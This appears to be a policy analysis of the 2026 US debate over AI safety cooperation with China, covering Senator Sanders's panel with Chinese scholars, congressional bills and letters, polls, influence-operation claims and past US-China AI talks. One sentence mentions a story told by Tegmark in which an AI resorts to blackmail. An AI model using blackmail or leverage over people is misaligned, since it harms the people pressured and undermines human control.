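Some of the harshest comments on the data center bill came from Democrats. Senator Mark Warner of Virginia, the vice chair of the Intelligence Committee, called a moratorium "idiocy" on the day Sanders announced it and said it "simply means China is going to move quicker" (Axios, *Sen. Warner calls AI data center moratorium championed by AOC "idiocy"*, 2026). Senator John Fetterman of Pennsylvania wrote that he refused to "help hand the lead in AI to China". Most lawmakers of both parties rejected the idea, according to Daly's *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026).

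Neither man opposes all regulation. Fox News reported that Fetterman said Congress could set "appropriate guardrails" without losing to China. In August, Warner and four other Democratic senators demanded answers about how the administration judges whether a frontier model threatens national security, according to the Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026). Both men were criticizing a halt to construction, a month before the panel, so their remarks are not evidence that they object to talking with Chinese scientists.

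At the time of the panel, Responsible Statecraft described Sanders as the only prominent politician calling for serious international cooperation on the risk. That was no longer true by September, when two groups of Democrats in Congress wrote to the administration shortly before Xi's planned visit to Washington.

On 18 September, Representatives Gregory Meeks, Ami Bera and Sara Jacobs and 26 other House Democrats wrote to Secretary of State Marco Rubio and to Bessent, asking for a sustained dialogue with China on AI safety. They wanted the two governments to agree on shared standards and red lines, set up a permanent channel for AI emergencies, and deal with the spread of advanced AI to third parties. They also wanted the administration to "facilitate dialogue between American and Chinese AI researchers", according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead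 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China* (2026). Sanders had organized something close to this in April, and Bessent had attacked him for it.

None of the four requests would slow American AI development. The House Democrats who want dialogue are mostly different people from those who want a moratorium. Of the ten members behind the House moratorium bill when Ocasio-Cortez introduced it, only Jim McGovern of Massachusetts is among the letter's 29 signers, though the others may not have objected to the letter. Casar, who signed the letter, unveiled the superintelligence ban five days later.

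Seventeen Democratic senators, led by Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, went further on 23 September. They asked Trump to negotiate a formal agreement with Xi on how companies develop, test and use frontier models. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping* quotes their request that the talks cover human control of autonomous systems and ways for each side to verify that the other is keeping the agreement. IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026) reports that they also asked Trump to consider a mutual pause in AI development, and that they did not want the talks to delay stronger safeguards at home. A mutual pause would slow American AI, but unlike the pause in the Sanders bill, it would also bind China.

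On the same day, Chuck Schumer, then the Senate minority leader, held a press conference with Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim to demand tighter limits on AI chip exports. Schumer said Trump was "handing China the technology it needs to win the AI race" (Roll Call, *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet*, 2026). Warren had also signed Van Hollen's letter. Kim, a former diplomat, had told Semafor in May that he was "not opposed" to an AI dialogue but wanted details.

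Wanting an agreement with China is compatible with wanting to deny it chips. The United States similarly restricted technology exports to the Soviet Union while negotiating with it on nuclear weapons. The two policies could still interfere with each other, because Beijing has denounced the chip bills and might demand relief from them in return for concessions on safety.

In September, Ro Khanna of California also called for an agreement with China to cover "basic inspections and safety standards". He is the senior Democrat on one of the most hawkish bodies in Congress, the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party.

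### Kinds of China hawk

Few prominent politicians, if any, reject all contact with Beijing on AI. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, was the most skeptical of the senators whose views Semafor collected after Trump's May trip. He doubted that China was "a trustworthy partner" and thought a dialogue would probably involve the theft of intellectual property, but even he said "there's always the possibility". Michael Sobolik, the Hudson Institute specialist who criticized the panel in April, came closer to opposing all contact when he warned Americans against partnering with the Chinese Communist Party on these questions, though a person can oppose a partnership and still support negotiations.

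Most hawks who have taken a position accept government talks, provided that the United States enters them as the stronger side. Banks holds this view, and Senator James Lankford, an Oklahoma Republican, goes further. He told Semafor that he supported the administration's approach and hoped for "some kind of international agreement". Trump told the United Nations on 22 September that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI and that the country that wins superintelligence "wins". Within days, he and Xi agreed to set up a channel on AI safety, as CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

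The usual phrase for this approach, "a position of strength", can refer to quite different policies. It might mean keeping the chip controls during talks, which is compatible with almost any safety agreement. But if it means that the United States must keep extending its lead, it rules out a mutual pause, because a pause would stop both countries where they are.

A smaller group of hawks fear AI itself as well as China. Steve Bannon has called AI one of the "most dangerous technologies in the history of mankind". Like Sanders, he opposes new data centers, and both attended the same AI conference in September. This is good evidence that he agrees with Sanders about the technology, but not that he would want Xue or Zeng at the Capitol.

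Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, who regards Beijing as an adversary, has been clearer. In a September op-ed for the Washington Examiner, *Tech insiders are building bunkers*, he urged Trump and Xi to "end the reckless competition" with an enforceable and verifiable deal. When Sanders and Casar published their proposed ban three weeks later, he praised them for taking the danger seriously but said "a more measured approach is necessary". He apparently wants limits that bind both countries and is reluctant to endorse the bill's limits on American companies.

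Banks shares some of these fears. In his May letter he wrote that it was unclear whether people could keep powerful AI under control. He also wrote that America must be the first to build AI that outperforms humans at AI research, and that such systems could lead to rapid, self-reinforcing improvement. These views are in tension, because building such AI first helps the United States only if Americans can control it, and Banks is unsure they can. He would presumably reply that it would be worse for China to build it first. People who think an uncontrolled AI would be about equally bad whoever built it have much more reason to want a deal.

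### Bills to restrict AI collaboration with China

Hawley introduced his bill on 29 January 2025, soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek alarmed American investors with a cheap and capable model. The bill, the U.S. Senate's *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* (2025), would ban imports of Chinese AI technology and exports of American AI technology to China. It would also ban Americans from doing AI research in China or with any Chinese university, laboratory, company or government body. An individual who broke the research ban could be fined up to $1 million, and an organization up to $100 million. Both would lose their federal contracts and grants.

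Tsinghua, where Xue works, would be an "entity of concern" under the bill, like every other Chinese university. Americans would probably break the law by joining the "safe zones" for joint safety work that he proposed at the panel, because the research ban does not distinguish safety research from other work. It is less clear how the bill would apply to a public conversation. It would prohibit Americans from transferring "information relating to research" on AI to people who work for a Chinese university, or receiving it from them. A prosecutor could perhaps apply that to a scientist who described unpublished experiments on a video call, but would struggle to apply it to general warnings about extinction.

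Gupta and Reddie (2025), in *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation*, argued that the bill would stifle innovation and damage the American technical dominance that Hawley wants to protect. The Senate sent the bill to the Judiciary Committee on the day Hawley introduced it, and the bill tracker wtfvote.us still showed no later action in June 2026. The bill and Sanders's bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and their sponsors will have to introduce them again.

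Bills to restrict hardware have much more support. Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, wants exporters to put location tracking on advanced chips, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a similar bill by 42 votes to 0 in March. Another bill, by Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska with Schumer, Kim and a fellow Republican, would press allied countries to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China. Senate Republicans agreed to put the Cotton and Ricketts proposals into the annual defense bill, according to Roll Call, and The Washington Sun reported in early December that Congress was still considering chip controls for that bill. Neither proposal would stop Americans from talking to Chinese scientists.

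### Is Bessent's position consistent?

Bessent is the hardest person to classify. In April he attacked Sanders for inviting foreign nationals to say how America should regulate AI. But he also organized a US-China summit for the American side and confirmed that AI was on its agenda, according to MeriTalk. After Trump's May trip, he said on CNBC that the two countries would discuss "best practices for AI" to keep powerful models away from nonstate actors. In September, House Democrats wrote to him and Rubio about the coming talks, evidently still regarding him as one of the people in charge.

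Both would fit the principle that only the executive branch should speak to Beijing about AI, since a foreign government can exploit confusion about who speaks for the United States. But Sanders negotiated nothing, and Bessent did not accuse him of usurping the president's role. Applied strictly, the principle would also forbid much ordinary contact between American and Chinese researchers, and Bessent had not proposed that.

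He more likely thinks that Americans can bargain with China but should not take its advice on domestic rules. That would also fit his remark on CNBC that the United States is "the undisputed leader" in AI. The position is coherent, but it is a weak criticism of the panel, because Tegmark made most of the proposals there for American regulation.

The distinction also becomes harder to maintain if the talks succeed. If the two governments agreed on best practices and Washington then expected American companies to follow them, Beijing would have helped write an American standard. That is far more influence than two academics could have over a video link. Bessent could answer that the president would have approved the result and received something for it. That is a real difference, but it would mean that Bessent objects to giving China influence without getting anything in return.

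The other explanation is partisanship. Sanders opposes the administration, and Bessent might have said nothing if a Republican had invited the same guests. His public remarks do not show which explanation is right. His response to the House Democrats' request for dialogue between American and Chinese researchers would be better evidence, because if the administration arranged such meetings itself, he could no longer object to the guests themselves.

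### What the polls show

Pollsters have asked Americans a lot about AI and about China, but less about cooperating with China on AI. The closest result comes from a June 2025 survey by the Committee of 100, a civic group of prominent Chinese Americans, and the research organization NORC. Zhou (2026) reported in the state-run China Daily that 59% of Americans in the survey wanted the US government to work more closely with China's. The question concerned "diplomatic issues and policies that affect both countries", according to The Star's *US-China cooperation backed by most Americans, new national survey reveals* (2026). That could include AI, but respondents may well have been thinking of trade or visas.

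Americans can favor cooperation without trusting China. In early May 2026, American Compass, a conservative think tank that wants tighter chip controls, surveyed 1,000 people with the polling company YouGov. According to its *Disfavored Nation* (2026), respondents saw China as a rival or adversary rather than an ally or potential partner. Both sponsors had a position to promote, but the results are compatible, and together they come close to the talks-from-strength view.

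Public worry about AI is widespread. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in September that 73% of respondents were concerned about a potential threat to human survival and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) cites another September poll, for Politico, in which 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity.

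Support is less certain when people have to consider losing the lead. Politico's respondents were split on whether slowing down was acceptable if the country might fall behind others, and Trump's voters were especially keen to stay ahead. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) had found in April that a majority of voters preferred stricter rules even if America might lose its lead. Opinion may have shifted over the summer, but the wording could easily explain the gap, since "stricter rules" sounds more attractive than "slow down". Both polls were about restraint that might let a rival get ahead. People might well answer differently if China had agreed to slow down too and the United States could verify it.

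## Whether the Chinese experts speak for themselves or for their government

Critics of the Capitol panel have claimed that Xue Lan and Zeng Yi have ties to the Chinese state, that their words served Beijing, and that Beijing was behind the event. Many treat the ties as proof of the other two claims, but almost every senior academic in China has state ties, so those claims need evidence of their own.

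### Two careers

Xue studies public policy and does not build AI systems. He earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and taught at George Washington University before returning to China in 1996. Pekingnology lists him as a distinguished professor at Tsinghua and dean of two institutions there, the Institute for AI International Governance and Schwarzman College. Stephen Schwarzman, an American financier and Trump donor, founded the college, which offers a master's program for Chinese and foreign students.

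Sanders introduced Xue as chair of the national expert committee on AI governance and a senior fellow at Brookings, the Washington think tank. The Brookings position is a nonresident affiliation, not a job. Sanders did not mention that Xue is also a counsellor of the State Council, China's cabinet. Sam Lyman emphasized this title in the Bitcoin Policy Institute's *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI* (2026), the fullest statement of the case against the two men. He called them both "officials tied to the Chinese government".

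Xue's title, counsellor, is easy to confuse with state councilor, a rank just below vice premier. The premier appoints scholars and other respected figures as counsellors to write policy suggestions, and they cannot give orders. So "official" overstates Xue's power, but the appointment does mean that the government values his advice, and Sanders's audience had good reason to want to know about it.

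Zeng is an AI researcher who has spent much of his career at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the state's main research organization. He now heads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. He belonged to the group that drafted UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI and later to the UN's High-level Advisory Board on AI, which delivered its final report in 2024. He told the panel that he had briefed the UN Security Council at its first meeting on AI, three years earlier. The UN chooses such experts as individuals, though it would probably hesitate to pick a Chinese scholar whom Beijing opposed.

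Both men sit on the expert committee, which the Ministry of Science and Technology set up in 2019. Fox News (2026) therefore called them "Chinese Ministry of Science-linked officials". They are linked to the ministry, but their main jobs are at a university and a research institute.

### What the committee does and what its members can say

Chinese ministries use expert committees to get technical advice, draft broad principles and explain policy to outsiders, but the committees do not make law. Xue's committee published eight principles for AI governance in 2019 and a set of ethical norms in 2021, while the binding rules have come from government bodies such as the Cyberspace Administration of China. At the panel, Xue said the committee's principles provided "general guidance" and that legislation followed.

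Members therefore know how officials think and may influence them, but cannot commit the government to anything. The ministry also picks people it is comfortable with, and a scholar who publicly attacked the leadership would not stay on as chair.

Chinese academics can be punished for criticizing their leaders, as happened at Xue's own university. Tsinghua suspended the law professor Xu Zhangrun in 2019 after he criticized Xi Jinping for removing presidential term limits. In 2020 Xu wrote an essay blaming Xi's style of rule for the early spread of the coronavirus. Police held him for several days that July, and Tsinghua dismissed him.

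AI safety is a much less dangerous subject for Chinese researchers, who publish on it in international journals and sign open letters about it. They have to be more careful where it touches on politics, such as censorship, surveillance or military uses of AI. Staff at state universities also usually need their employer's permission to travel abroad, and may need it to meet foreign politicians. Neither Xue nor Zeng has said publicly whether he asked for permission before joining the video call. Someone in authority very likely knew about it, since the Treasury Secretary had attacked the event two days earlier.

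A Chinese scholar's silence is weak evidence of what he thinks. Xue might disapprove of censorship without criticizing it. His agreement with the official line is not very informative either, because he would probably express it whatever he thought. A departure from that line is more revealing, since it carries some risk and brings no obvious reward at home.

Xue also seems to have prepared his answers. Two weeks after the panel, his Institute for AI International Governance published its own version of them, *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026). It includes a question in which Sanders quotes an old lecture where Xue called geopolitical rivalry "the big elephant in the room", but Sanders never asks that question in Pekingnology's transcript. The institute probably worked from notes Xue had written for questions he received in advance.

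Notes are normal for someone speaking live in a second language. They would also have made it easy for a superior to approve Xue's remarks, though there is no sign that one did. His spoken remarks differ only slightly from the institute's text, but he expressed a little more worry when speaking. He told Sanders that people must learn to "cope with" AI, where the text has "embrace", and he began his account of Chinese policy by saying that China "recognizes the AI risks", which is not in the text.

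### The denial of a race

Xue came closest to Beijing's line when he rejected the "inaccurate narrative" of an AI race between the United States and China. He argued that a disruptive invention could change which companies lead, as it has in other industries. In his view, the real contest is a global one to build the best model that is also safe and reliable.

Chinese state media also present fear of Chinese AI as an American invention. One example is the People's Daily Online article *From dark money campaigns to official narratives* (2026), on how the United States "hypes" the threat. At home, though, China's leaders talk openly about competition. Lyman quotes Xi's 2018 statement that AI would help China "gain the initiative in global science and technology competition" and cites a 2017 government plan to make China the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030.

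Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as competing along several axes, constrained by their industry's limits and guided by government priorities. That description, from Brookings' Kyle Chan, is more useful than calling the competition a single race or denying that there is one. According to Capelouto (2026) in *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash*, Chan told Congress that the winner will be whoever best turns AI into broad economic and social gains, not just whoever builds the most powerful model. Chan still wants export controls and government help for building data centers, so rejecting the idea of a single race does not mean wanting America to slow down.

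Xue was right if he meant only that companies do most of the competing and that there is no single finish line. But the two governments are also trying to get ahead of each other, and he had partly admitted this earlier in the evening. He named geopolitics as one of three reasons why countries have failed to agree on guardrails, along with uncertainty about the risks and the speed of the technology.

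### The United Nations and the "AI divide"

Beijing wants the UN to be the main forum for global AI rules. Its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative supported creating an international body within the UN framework and opposed "exclusive groups" that keep other countries from developing AI. In 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a new World AI Cooperation Organization. Kynge (2026) argues in *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* that as China's models catch up with American ones, it also wants to set the rules for using them.

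Xue was less enthusiastic about the UN than his government is, since he counted its work on AI among the fragmented efforts. Neither he nor Zeng suggested giving the UN more authority.

Xue did repeat the official line on what he called the "AI divide". He said it would be "frightening" if a few countries and companies had the most powerful tool and everyone else had nothing. Li had warned in 2025 that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and in 2024 China sponsored a UN resolution on helping poorer countries build their AI abilities. Many governments sincerely share this aim, which also suits Chinese companies looking for customers in the developing world.

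Xue said nothing about American chip controls, which Chinese diplomats regularly denounce. He had discussed them in a February 2025 interview with CGTN, China's state broadcaster for foreign audiences. Perhaps he was being tactful, but if Beijing had sent him to Washington to deliver its complaints, he would very likely have included the main one.

### The account of Chinese regulation

The two men sounded most like government spokesmen when Sanders asked how China regulates AI. Xue called the approach "agile", meaning that regulators act quickly even if the rules have holes, work with companies instead of playing "cat and mouse", and avoid heavy punishment unless there is a clear danger to the public. He also called it "adaptive", because China started with principles, added laws on data and cybersecurity, and then issued separate measures for new technologies such as generative AI, rather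 than trying to write one overarching law. Companies have signed voluntary safety commitments, which Xue helped organize.

The outline is accurate. Yu (2026) notes in *China's Approach to AI* that many outside observers also call China's approach "vertical", in contrast to the European Union's "horizontal" one. Xue conceded that the system has "weaknesses and problems here and there" and that governance always has to "play the catch-up game". The admission is real but safe. He did not name a rule that had failed or a company that had broken the rules, and his institute kept the phrase "weaknesses and problems" in its published version.

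He also left out political censorship. The generative AI measures he cited require providers to uphold "core socialist values", and Lyman points out that Chinese models must pass an ideological review. When Sanders asked about children's mental health, Xue talked about rules to keep online information accurate and safe, both for children and for "social safety". A listener unfamiliar with the Chinese system would not have guessed that these rules also protect the Communist Party from criticism.

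Zeng then described new measures from ten ministries, which he said keep AI services from offering children very close, humanlike interactions. Like Xue, he presented his government's work favorably. Krueger called the US Senate's failure to discuss the risk "appalling". He could say so without fearing for his job, whereas Zeng could not have criticized Beijing in the same way.

### Superintelligence

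Zeng's views on superintelligence are the best evidence that he speaks for himself. When he told Sanders that "we should stop superintelligence", he went well beyond Chinese policy at the time. Official documents called for AI that is safe and under human control, and a government-backed safety framework from September 2025 listed loss of control among the risks, but none of this amounted to a ban on superintelligence. The Communist Party's recommendations for the current five-year plan call for faster AI innovation and a nationwide "AI+" program to spread its use.

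A halt would bind Chinese developers as well as American ones. Whichever country was ahead would lose more from it, so a skeptic could say that Beijing risks little by letting its scholars ask for one. But Zeng was asking for a policy that his government had not adopted and that conflicts with its economic plans.

Xue has backed a halt too, but Zeng, not Xue, mentioned this, and Xue never uses the word "superintelligence" in the transcript. Xue holds the more official positions of the two and was also more careful.

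Zeng backed up his doubts with mathematics. In the 1920s David Hilbert hoped to show that mathematics was consistent, complete and decidable by a mechanical procedure. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no procedure can tell, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop. Zeng inferred that people may never be able to create a "100% safe AI" and called this "a scientific fact". That claim is too strong, because Turing's result only rules out a single test that works on all programs. Engineers can still prove things about a particular program if they design it to be checkable. Companies do not design today's large models that way, so Zeng has a better case for his practical advice, to maximize safety instead of expecting perfection, than for his mathematical claim.

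His other remarks were just as personal. He said his institute had identified 94 classes of AI safety threat and found a counterpart for each in human society, which makes AI a "mirror" of human faults. He thought the AI in Tegmark's blackmail story got the idea from human data. He also worried that AI companies encourage people to think current systems really understand them, and he cited the Ming dynasty philosopher Wang Yangming on uniting knowledge with action. He sounds like a researcher who brings his favorite ideas to every talk, and hardly any of these ideas are useful as propaganda.

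Zeng told the panel that the world needs scientists who "speak for the truth from the perspective of science", in a "very independent role". He came fairly close to that standard when he discussed superintelligence, but he and Xue did not when they described Chinese regulation.

### The Bitcoin Policy Institute's argument

An influence operation is a covert or coordinated effort by a state to shape opinion or policy in another country. Lyman, whose report came out on 18 May, called the panel "the culmination of an influence campaign". His argument goes roughly like this:

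1. China wants to lead the world in AI and gains if America builds fewer data centers.
2. Chinese state media tell Americans that data centers raise their electricity bills, while Beijing pays up to half the energy costs of data centers at home.
3. Xue and Zeng hold state-linked posts and often appear in the same media.
4. Foreign money reaches American groups that campaign against data centers. Some comes from Neville Roy Singham, a US businessman in Shanghai, and some from European billionaires.
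5. Sanders introduced a bill to halt data centers and then gave Xue and Zeng a platform.

China's interest in a slower American buildout is hard to dispute, and even Masley grants it in *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role*. Chinese state media have also criticized data centers. CGTN blamed them for a spike in American energy prices in October 2025, and China Daily called their power demand "a new source of economic strain" in March 2026. Both outlets published under their own names, so this was open propaganda rather than a covert operation.

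Lyman also shows that both scholars have publicly backed official messages. Zeng wrote a China Daily op-ed in 2022 that used Xi's slogan about a "community with a shared future for mankind", and Global Times, a nationalist tabloid, has featured him at least four times since 2023. China Daily and Global Times featured Xue at least six times in 2024 and 2025. The articles and interviews that Lyman describes are about AI governance and chip controls, not data centers, yet he writes that the two had promoted Beijing's views on "exactly the same set of US policy debates the moratorium addresses". Neither scholar mentioned data centers at the Capitol.

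His account of Xue contains three errors, all of which make Xue seem more scripted. He places the CGTN interview less than three months before the panel, but it took place 14 months before. He says that Xue repeated his position on export controls at the panel, but the transcript doesn't show this. And he says that Xue called the controls "counterproductive", although he had earlier attributed the word to CGTN's summary of the interview.

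Singham's funding is a more serious subject. In 2023 the New York Times found that his network of nonprofits worked closely with Chinese state media and spread Chinese propaganda. Lyman cites a Fox News estimate that Singham put about $278 million into six American nonprofits between 2017 and 2023, but he does not connect the money to the panel or show that any of it reached Sanders, Xue or Zeng.

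The billionaires are Hansjörg Wyss, who is Swiss, and Alan Parker, who is British. Their foundations support environmental and progressive causes. Lyman's evidence of a link to Beijing is mostly that Parker's foundation gave grants to groups that try to reduce pollution from China's overseas construction projects. He also notes that more than 230 organizations, some funded by these donors, asked for a national moratorium in December 2025, and that Sanders's bill followed 107 days later, which he sees as a sign of coordination. American advocacy groups often ask for a law and then get a sympathetic senator to introduce it, so the timing is weak evidence of foreign influence, especially Chinese influence.

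Lyman leaves open whether the various streams "formally coordinate", which he considers a matter for investigators. This is a large concession, because without coordination the panel cannot be the culmination of a campaign, only one of many events that Beijing probably liked.

The institute has an interest in the outcome. It promotes Bitcoin and has spent two years arguing that America must lead in computing infrastructure, including for AI. Lyman was Bessent's chief speechwriter at the Treasury and before that worked for Riot Platforms, a cryptocurrency and AI infrastructure company. He discloses all this at the end of the report, and readers can check much of his evidence because it is public. Domino Theory criticized the research for lacking rigorous independent investigation and pointed out that Lyman drew on the same state media articles as an earlier piece in the conservative Washington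 Free Beacon.

### How the claim spread

Within three weeks Republicans in Congress were citing the report. On 4 June Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and two colleagues asked the FBI and the president's science advisers for a briefing on foreign campaigns against American AI. They relied on Lyman's work and a similar investigation by Power the Future (The Washington Times, 2026). They said the evidence "strongly suggests foreign influence campaigns" (Gizmodo, 2026). That evidence consisted of funding relationships, overlapping messages and ideological alignment, according to E&E News' *Republicans probe China's influence in data center opposition*.

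On 10 June, Senator Tom Cotton cited the panel in a letter asking the Justice Department to investigate. He complained that two of the four panelists were "Chinese government affiliates" and that Tsinghua, where one of them teaches, hosts several defense research laboratories (Senator Cotton's office, 2026). The laboratories would be a good reason for caution if Americans planned to share unpublished technical work with Tsinghua, but they are much less relevant to a public conversation with a professor of public policy.

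Cotton also wrote that "various investigations" had found the Chinese government to be the "ultimate paymaster" of Singham's network. In Lyman's report, that phrase comes from a Delhi police charge sheet in a case about an Indian news site, and a charge sheet only makes accusations. Lyman had already overstated the accusation in his conclusion by writing that the payments were "judicially identified" as Chinese, and Cotton overstated it further.

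On 21 July, six House Republicans sent the Justice Department another letter, which Representative Gooden's office (2026) published. They cited Lyman's report and asked whether groups that lobby on AI should register as foreign agents. They also cited Fox News reports that a grand jury was looking into Singham's funding of left-wing groups. Any charges could strengthen Lyman's case about the nonprofits, but would not by themselves be evidence about Xue or Zeng. The six did not mention either man or the panel.

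Writers at conservative think tanks were harsher. In his July article for AEI, Michael Rosen wrote that covert Chinese activity online made Sanders's decision to host the panel look "even more reprehensible". But he also called Sanders's help to China "unwitting" and conceded that the online campaign had had little effect. In *Is China Working Against U.S. Data Centers?*, a Heritage Foundation commentary, Owen (2026) described Xue and Zeng as longtime representatives, "either directly or informally", of Communist Party institutions. He doubted their sincerity because they called for restraint in Washington while Beijing pressed ahead. But Xue and Zeng do not decide what Beijing does, and Tegmark and Krueger are not considered insincere for calling for restraint while American companies press ahead.

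### What investigators found

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (10 June 2026) describes the covert activity that Rosen had in mind. OpenAI had banned two clusters of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. People in the first cluster wrote their prompts in Chinese and posed as Americans online. They asked ChatGPT for short comments and comic strips that blamed data centers for rising electricity bills, then posted them on X next to links to genuine news stories. OpenAI thinks these people probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. The same people also tried to harass Chinese dissidents abroad.

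The second cluster produced comments and cartoons attacking American tariffs and technology policy. Its operators specified that the cartoons should show Trump and never Xi. They used terms typical of China's public security system, and one called his accounts a "water army", a common Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood a platform. OpenAI could not establish which institution the operators belonged to.

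Both operations failed. Most of the posts got little or no response, and OpenAI put the operations in the lowest category of a scale for how far such campaigns spread, with activity on one platform and "no evidence of breakout". OpenAI had reasons to exaggerate the threat, since it builds data centers and accounts connected to the second cluster had spread false stories about leaks of ChatGPT data, so its finding of minimal impact is more credible. But it could only see how people used its own product, and other operators may have used Chinese models. OpenAI did not connect either cluster with Xue, Zeng or the panel.

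More evidence came in August, when X said it had identified 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts. About 200 of them, or one in a thousand, had posted in ways that could manipulate the debate about AI and energy. *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (Axios, 2026) reported these numbers, but its headline is much stronger than they justify. The article also cites a University of Pennsylvania survey in which 61% of Americans opposed new data centers in their area, opposition too widespread for a few hundred accounts to explain.

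Independent researchers have mostly reached the same view. Darren Linvill, who tracks foreign influence campaigns at Clemson University, said "We haven't found much" in an NPR story published by Michigan Public as *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026). In his experience, Chinese state media focus more on promoting China's own data centers. He could not rule out that Beijing secretly pays influencers, but he saw no need for it to, because the Americans who object to data centers are real people with real opinions. In the Ford School's *Green*, Ben Green of the University of Michigan doubted that China would spend the immense resources such a campaign would require.

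NPR also looked into a claim by Kevin O'Leary, a television personality who is investing in a huge data center in Utah, that two local organizations were working for China. One of them, Alliance for a Better Utah, reported revenue of about $200,000 in 2024, in line with the previous decade. Its staff said they had laughed at the idea that Beijing was sending them millions.

Samm Sacks, a specialist in US-China technology policy, told Capelouto that Chinese state media were probably "riding that wave" of American anger about data centers rather than starting it. In June, People's Daily Online similarly used a WIRED report by Taylor Lorenz as evidence that the Chinese threat is hype. Lorenz had reported that Build American AI, whose director attacked Sanders's panel, was behind a campaign that paid influencers to promote AI and stoke fears about China. According to Domino Theory, she also wrote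 that many viewers were probably unaware that the messages came from corporate interests. People's Daily Online plainly had a motive, as CGTN does when it covers American electricity prices, but this does not make Lorenz's reporting or the price figures wrong.

### Who arranged the panel

There is no public evidence that Beijing arranged the event. In a May statement from his office, Sanders wrote that he had "convened" the scientists, and Xue's institute also says he convened and chaired the event. These accounts are weak evidence, since Sanders and the institute would presumably say the same even if someone in Beijing had suggested the idea.

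The timing is better evidence, because Sanders had introduced his data center bill a month earlier and did not need Chinese guests to persuade him. Tegmark could have recommended Zeng and Xue to him, since all three had backed the same statement on superintelligence, though no one has said publicly how the invitations came about. If Beijing had planned the evening to slow American data center construction or end chip controls, Zeng and Xue would probably have raised those subjects, but neither did.

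More plausibly, Chinese officials knew about the invitation and were happy for the two men to accept. The officials had little to lose from a televised conversation in which respected Chinese scholars called for cooperation and an American senator thanked them for it. If so, Beijing could veto who appears, much as Moscow could with the Soviet scientists who came to the Senate in 1983, but that would not make the speakers' arguments less sincere.

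Showing more than this would require evidence such as a request from a Chinese official to Sanders's staff, a payment, or instructions to Xue or Zeng about what to say. None of the critics has produced such evidence. Sanders could still have made their case harder to argue by disclosing Xue's State Council appointment himself when he mentioned Brookings.

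## What US-China government talks on AI have produced

The United States and China have held few Track 1 talks on AI, meaning official meetings between government representatives. Delegations discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024 and in New York in September 2026, and the two presidents discussed it at five of their meetings between November 2023 and November 2026. So far the two governments have agreed on a sentence about nuclear weapons, a dialogue on AI, and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. They were still setting up the channel in mid-November.

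### Geneva, May 2024

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to AI talks when they met near San Francisco in November 2023, and their officials held the first session in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The White House National Security Council and the State Department jointly led the American side. Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department headed a team of technical experts. The Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side. China's science, industry, economic planning and internet agencies had only a supporting role, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*.

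The Americans wanted to discuss the most extreme risks in detail and complained about misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese delegation objected to American export controls on AI chips and wanted the United Nations to have the central role in global rules, an idea the Americans did not endorse. Each government published its own summary afterwards. The Americans described the talks as "candid and constructive", and the Chinese summary was similarly polite. The delegations issued no joint statement and did not agree on any project or rules.

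Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, writes in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026) that these first talks "failed to deliver meaningful progress". He blames the choice of delegates, since Washington sent technical experts while Beijing sent foreign policy experts who hoped to get the export controls lifted. MacCarthy and Schonander also blame this mismatch, but they say the meeting was about military uses of AI.

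Better-matched delegations would have had a limited effect. If Beijing mainly wanted relief from the chip controls, Chinese scientists could not have obtained it either. Singer says Washington rejected a "chips for safety" deal in 2024 that would have eased the controls in return for Chinese safety commitments, and he thinks it should reject one again.

Geopolitechs is less critical, describing Geneva as "setting up the table" and saying nobody should have expected immediate results. That seems fair for a first session between rivals. But Geneva achieved little even by this modest standard, since the two governments later agreed to a second round and never held it under Biden.

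### The nuclear statement and the lapse in 2025

Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents in Lima in November 2024. The White House announced that both had "affirmed the need to maintain human control" over decisions to use nuclear weapons. That affirmation took "a year of grinding diplomacy," according to *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), published by CNAS, a Washington think tank that specializes in defense.

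The sentence is still the clearest limit on AI that both countries' leaders have endorsed in writing, but it is not a binding agreement. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that neither side made its restraint depend on the other's, and that the diplomats negotiated only when and how to announce the statement. Each government presumably wanted to keep people in charge of its nuclear weapons anyway. The statement would pass the test that Senator Banks proposed for talks with China, since the United States would want this policy even if China cheated.

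Biden and Xi endorsed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but an AI system could still analyze the radar data or recommend a response. A president who acts on a false warning from such a system is still formally in control. The two leaders also didn't agree on a way for each side to verify that the other is keeping its word.

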